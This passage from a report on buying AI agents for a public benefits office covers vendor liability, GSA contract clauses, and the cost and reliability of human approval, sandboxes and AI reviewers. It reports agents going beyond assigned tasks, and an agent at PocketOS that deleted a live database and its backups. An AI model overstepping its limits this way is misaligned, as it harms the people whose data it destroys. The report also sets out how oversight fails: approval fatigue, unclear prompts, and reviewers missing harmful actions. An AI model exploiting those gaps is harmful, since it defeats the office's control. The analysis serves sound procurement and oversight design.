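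Even if the model developer won't answer questions or promise anything, an integrator can still answer for its own harness, name the model version it uses and state what the developer has declined to disclose. The Legal 500 notes that a contractor under the GSA clause may depend on the model provider to tell it about changes and incidents, and should update its supplier agreements to secure that information. Before signing, the office should ask to see the relevant part of that agreement, because a promise to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery gives little protection if the integrator has no right to be told about them.

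The vendor has a stronger argument when it says the office can undo its protections by changing the settings. If an administrator gives the agent's account access to every case, the vendor shouldn't be liable for that decision. Mayer Brown expects agent contracts to need shared responsibility, since each side may control and see things the other can't. The harness should therefore record who changed each setting and when. The vendor is responsible for the limits while the settings match the annex, and warns the office when it can see that they don't.

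Liability exclusions can make a precise statement much less valuable. Commercial software terms commonly offer the product "as is", exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's total liability at about a year's fees. Terms for AI products often add that the customer is responsible for checking the output. If the office pays $100,000 a year and a false statement leads to the disclosure of 20,000 records, informing and helping each resident at $10 each would cost $200,000. A cap of one year's fees would limit the vendor's liability to half of that, and the vendor might argue that the whole sum is an excluded indirect loss.

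The office can ask that the exclusions not apply to false signed statements, and that the contract list investigation, notification and the repair of records as direct losses. A small vendor may reasonably reply that it can't insure against unlimited liability. A fair compromise would be a higher cap for these losses, perhaps five times the annual fee and backed by insurance, with no cap for deliberate deception. For a federal buyer, such a cap would not limit what the government can recover under the False Claims Act. If a vendor won't accept any liability, even for limits its own code enforces, the office should give its statement little weight when comparing bids.

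## What do these controls cost in time and usefulness?

A vendor that accepts liability for its agent's limits will charge for building and proving them. The office also has its own compliance work, such as testing the agent and reading the vendor's evidence. Bids won't show the time clerks lose when they stop work to approve actions, or the useful tasks the agent can no longer do. Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. For example, if the office blocks an action outright instead of requiring approval, clerks have fewer requests to read but more tasks to do by hand.

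### How carefully people read approval requests

Anthropic has published the most figures on interruptions, all from its coding agent, Claude Code. It has a commercial interest in these figures because it uses them to promote features that replace approval requests.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can reach. The agent can run commands within those limits without asking for permission. Anthropic says the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% "in our internal usage", but doesn't say how many people used it or for how long. Its engineers may also work differently from a benefits office's IT team.

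Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the figure comes from telemetry, the data the product collects about its own use. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%.

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who see many requests to approve them without reading. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove it, because most commands that a coding agent runs are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an AI model reviews commands instead of a person, blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught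 about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so the study may exaggerate how careless people are at work. But independent research also finds that many people don't read requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true picture could be worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

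Even a careful reader can't judge an approval request that omits important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script contains.

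The office's clerks are probably more like the participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Yan's participants saw few prompts, all in plain language, and some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

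The office should use similarly plain wording and keep requests rare, but it can't rely on that alone. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The harness should block any action the office could not tolerate, rather than ask a clerk about it.

### What approvals take out of a working day

Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a day for each clerk, and each approval takes 15 seconds. Approving everything would take

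200 × 15 seconds = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

If the harness asks only about the 5% of actions that are irreversible or send data out, the clerk has ten requests to read:

10 × 15 seconds = 150 seconds, or 2.5 minutes.

In an office of 40 clerks, approving everything would take about 33 hours a day, the work of more than four full-time employees. Under the narrower rule, it would take 100 minutes a day.

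The 15 seconds is an assumption. Yan's participants averaged 142 seconds for 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, the 50 minutes would fall to about 26. But they were reading short descriptions, and a letter to a resident takes longer. The 5% may also be too low for the correspondence agent. If it answers 20 emails a day for each clerk, sending replies alone makes up 10% of its actions, and at a minute per reply the clerk spends 20 minutes a day reading them. The 5% is more realistic for the IT team's agent, which mostly reads and edits files.

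The narrower rule lets the other 190 actions run without a clerk's approval, and some of those can also do harm. The agent could write the wrong payment date in a resident's file, and the resident may miss her rent before a clerk notices and corrects the mistake. It could also change the address on file, which sends nothing out but determines where the next letter goes. The harness should therefore still check all 200 actions against its rules, which takes none of the clerk's time.

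The rule also depends on someone sorting the actions correctly. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories by their descriptions. When a rule banned a whole category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. The office should have a person approve the list and set the harness to require approval for any action that isn't on it.

### Does a person always have to be involved?

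MeriTalk (2026) reported that two US officials disagreed about this at an event in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said the human "has always to be in the loop". He also stressed keeping personal and law enforcement information inside agency networks.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

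If "in the loop" means approving every action, the time calculation supports Rojas, and the evidence on fatigue suggests that many of those approvals would be of little use. But monitoring may detect a leaked record only after it has left the system, and the PocketOS agent deleted a live database in nine seconds. Phogat's argument is stronger when nobody can undo the action. Monitoring also needs staff to respond to alerts.

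An agency could satisfy much of both positions by having people set the agent's limits and approve only its most serious actions. Rojas also said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. An agent with fewer privileges can take fewer dangerous actions, so people have fewer to approve.

### Tasks the agent can no longer do

In tests, agents completed a smaller share of tasks under isolation designs, though the drop was smaller with the strongest models. Controls can also block legitimate actions. When Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which is less than one a day for an agent taking 200 harmless actions daily. A quick first filter, used alone, wrongly flagged 8.5%, or about 17 a day.

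But the full reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick filter. A vendor that advertises few interruptions should therefore also disclose how many harmful actions its reviewer misses.

Sandboxes also add work, because someone has to configure access for each new capability, and a tool that needs the wider network may not work at all. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the user's own), so the whole product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine but left code execution inside it. Customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve its logs afterwards.

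The office can use a one-month trial to measure the extra work these controls create. The harness would list every task the agent refused or abandoned, and a clerk would record which were legitimate and how long they took by hand. Some refusals will add no work. For example, if the agent refuses to accept a new address from an email, a clerk has to phone the resident, but the office should make that call anyway.

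### What vendors told GSA about the burden

In March 2026, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed a clause for all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The narrower June draft exempted common commercial products and contracts in which the language model was incidental.

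Vendors still had serious objections. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that several duties were written as if the contractor owned and ran the model, although most contractors only integrate or use one. For example, a contractor would have had to certify within 30 days of award whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, but model providers typically don't disclose this to customers. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a provider refuses to cooperate. It also feared that contracting officers would add the clause as a precaution when it might not apply.

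The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized firms, objected to the June draft's definition of a "material change" as any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. It argued that because modern software can change many times a day, a contractor might have to collect and report hundreds or thousands of changes.

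The draft also let the government assess models without disclosing its methods, unless it used the results to end a contract. The contractor could also have to pay decommissioning costs. The association warned that firms would raise their prices to cover this risk, and that small firms often lack the lawyers to interpret vague terms. It asked GSA to base the clause's scope on the amount and sensitivity of the government data, and to exempt developers who publish open models without hosting them.

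GSA accepted some of these points, for example by limiting the flow-down to subcontractors that handle Government Data. FedScoop reports that it also removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A GSA spokesperson said the agency was trying to reduce duplicate compliance burdens.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final text a "significant improvement". Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said parts could still make it harder for technology companies to enter the public sector market. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term she found unclear.

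Vendors can reasonably object to promising things that only a model developer controls and to reporting every routine update. Their objection to precise demands on the harness is weaker, because the integrator can test each version once and share the results with every customer. A precise demand, such as "the harness refuses any recipient who is not on file", also needs less legal interpretation than a duty to avoid anything that "could affect" security. If the office drops the demand, it avoids the compliance cost but accepts a greater risk of a leak. In the earlier example, the disclosure of 20,000 records cost $200,000 to put right.

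Small firms are at a disadvantage because the cost of an audit doesn't shrink with the size of the vendor. A $30,000 audit would take 30% of the revenue from a single $100,000 contract, but 0.3% of $10 million in sales. Several offices could share one audit of the harness, and each could repeat only the boundary tests on its own settings. Sharing would also save the offices work, since a full acceptance test can take about three weeks.

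### Reducing friction without dropping a control

A sandbox suits the IT team's agent because most of the agent's commands affect only files inside the sandbox. It helps the correspondence agent much less, because that agent needs the case system and the mail server, which are outside the sandbox.

The office can make more actions reversible so fewer need approval. The case system could keep the previous version of each file, and the mail server could hold replies for 30 minutes so a clerk can cancel them. The delay helps only if someone looks at the replies during that time. The agent must also have no access to the saved versions. The agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database.

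Batching means collecting requests and showing them together, perhaps twice a day. The clerk is interrupted less often but still has to make every decision, and an "approve all" button would make it easy for her to approve requests without reading them. Larger decisions may hold people's attention better. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

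Letting each clerk write standing rules looks less promising. One group in Yan's study decided in advance whether the agent could take actions such as spending money or deleting things always, never or only after asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The average number of approval prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action, and did not reliably save time. The office should therefore set the rules centrally.

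An AI reviewer can replace approvals that clerks would give without reading, but it only makes harmful actions less likely and doesn't rule them out. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for several Claude Code plans, and it intends to do the same for business customers after notifying their administrators. If the office relies on human approval, its administrator should lock auto mode off so that an update can't replace the person with a model.

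The office can also match its requirements to the harm each action could do. Claude Code's auto mode already works roughly this way. Reading a file needs no review, edits inside the project go ahead because users can reverse them, and riskier commands go to the reviewer. For the correspondence agent, the requirements might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Control | Evidence from the vendor |
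|---|---|---|---|
| Read the assigned case | The agent misunderstands the record | Automatic check | Settings |
| Save an internal note | A clerk relies on a false statement | Automatic check, with the previous version kept | Settings and a test of the undo function |
| Send a fixed-text reply to the address on file | The resident gets the wrong payment date | Automatic check and a 30-minute delay | Boundary tests |
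| Send a reply that the model wrote | The reply misleads the resident or reveals confidential details | A clerk reads it first | Boundary tests and adaptive attacks |
| Change a bank account | A thief receives the payments | Two people approve after phoning the resident | The same tests, checked by an independent auditor |

If 15 of the 20 daily replies use fixed text, the clerk has to read only the other five, which takes 5 minutes instead of 20. The table also reduces the burden on small vendors, because a firm whose agent only reads cases and saves notes would not need to pay for an audit.

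The association's proposal to scale duties by the sensitivity of the data would not be enough for agents. The IT team's agent may never see a resident's record, but a change it makes to the benefits website could affect everyone who applies. The office should also reassess the harm whenever the vendor adds a tool. For example, internal notes need much stricter control if a tool added later emails them to residents.
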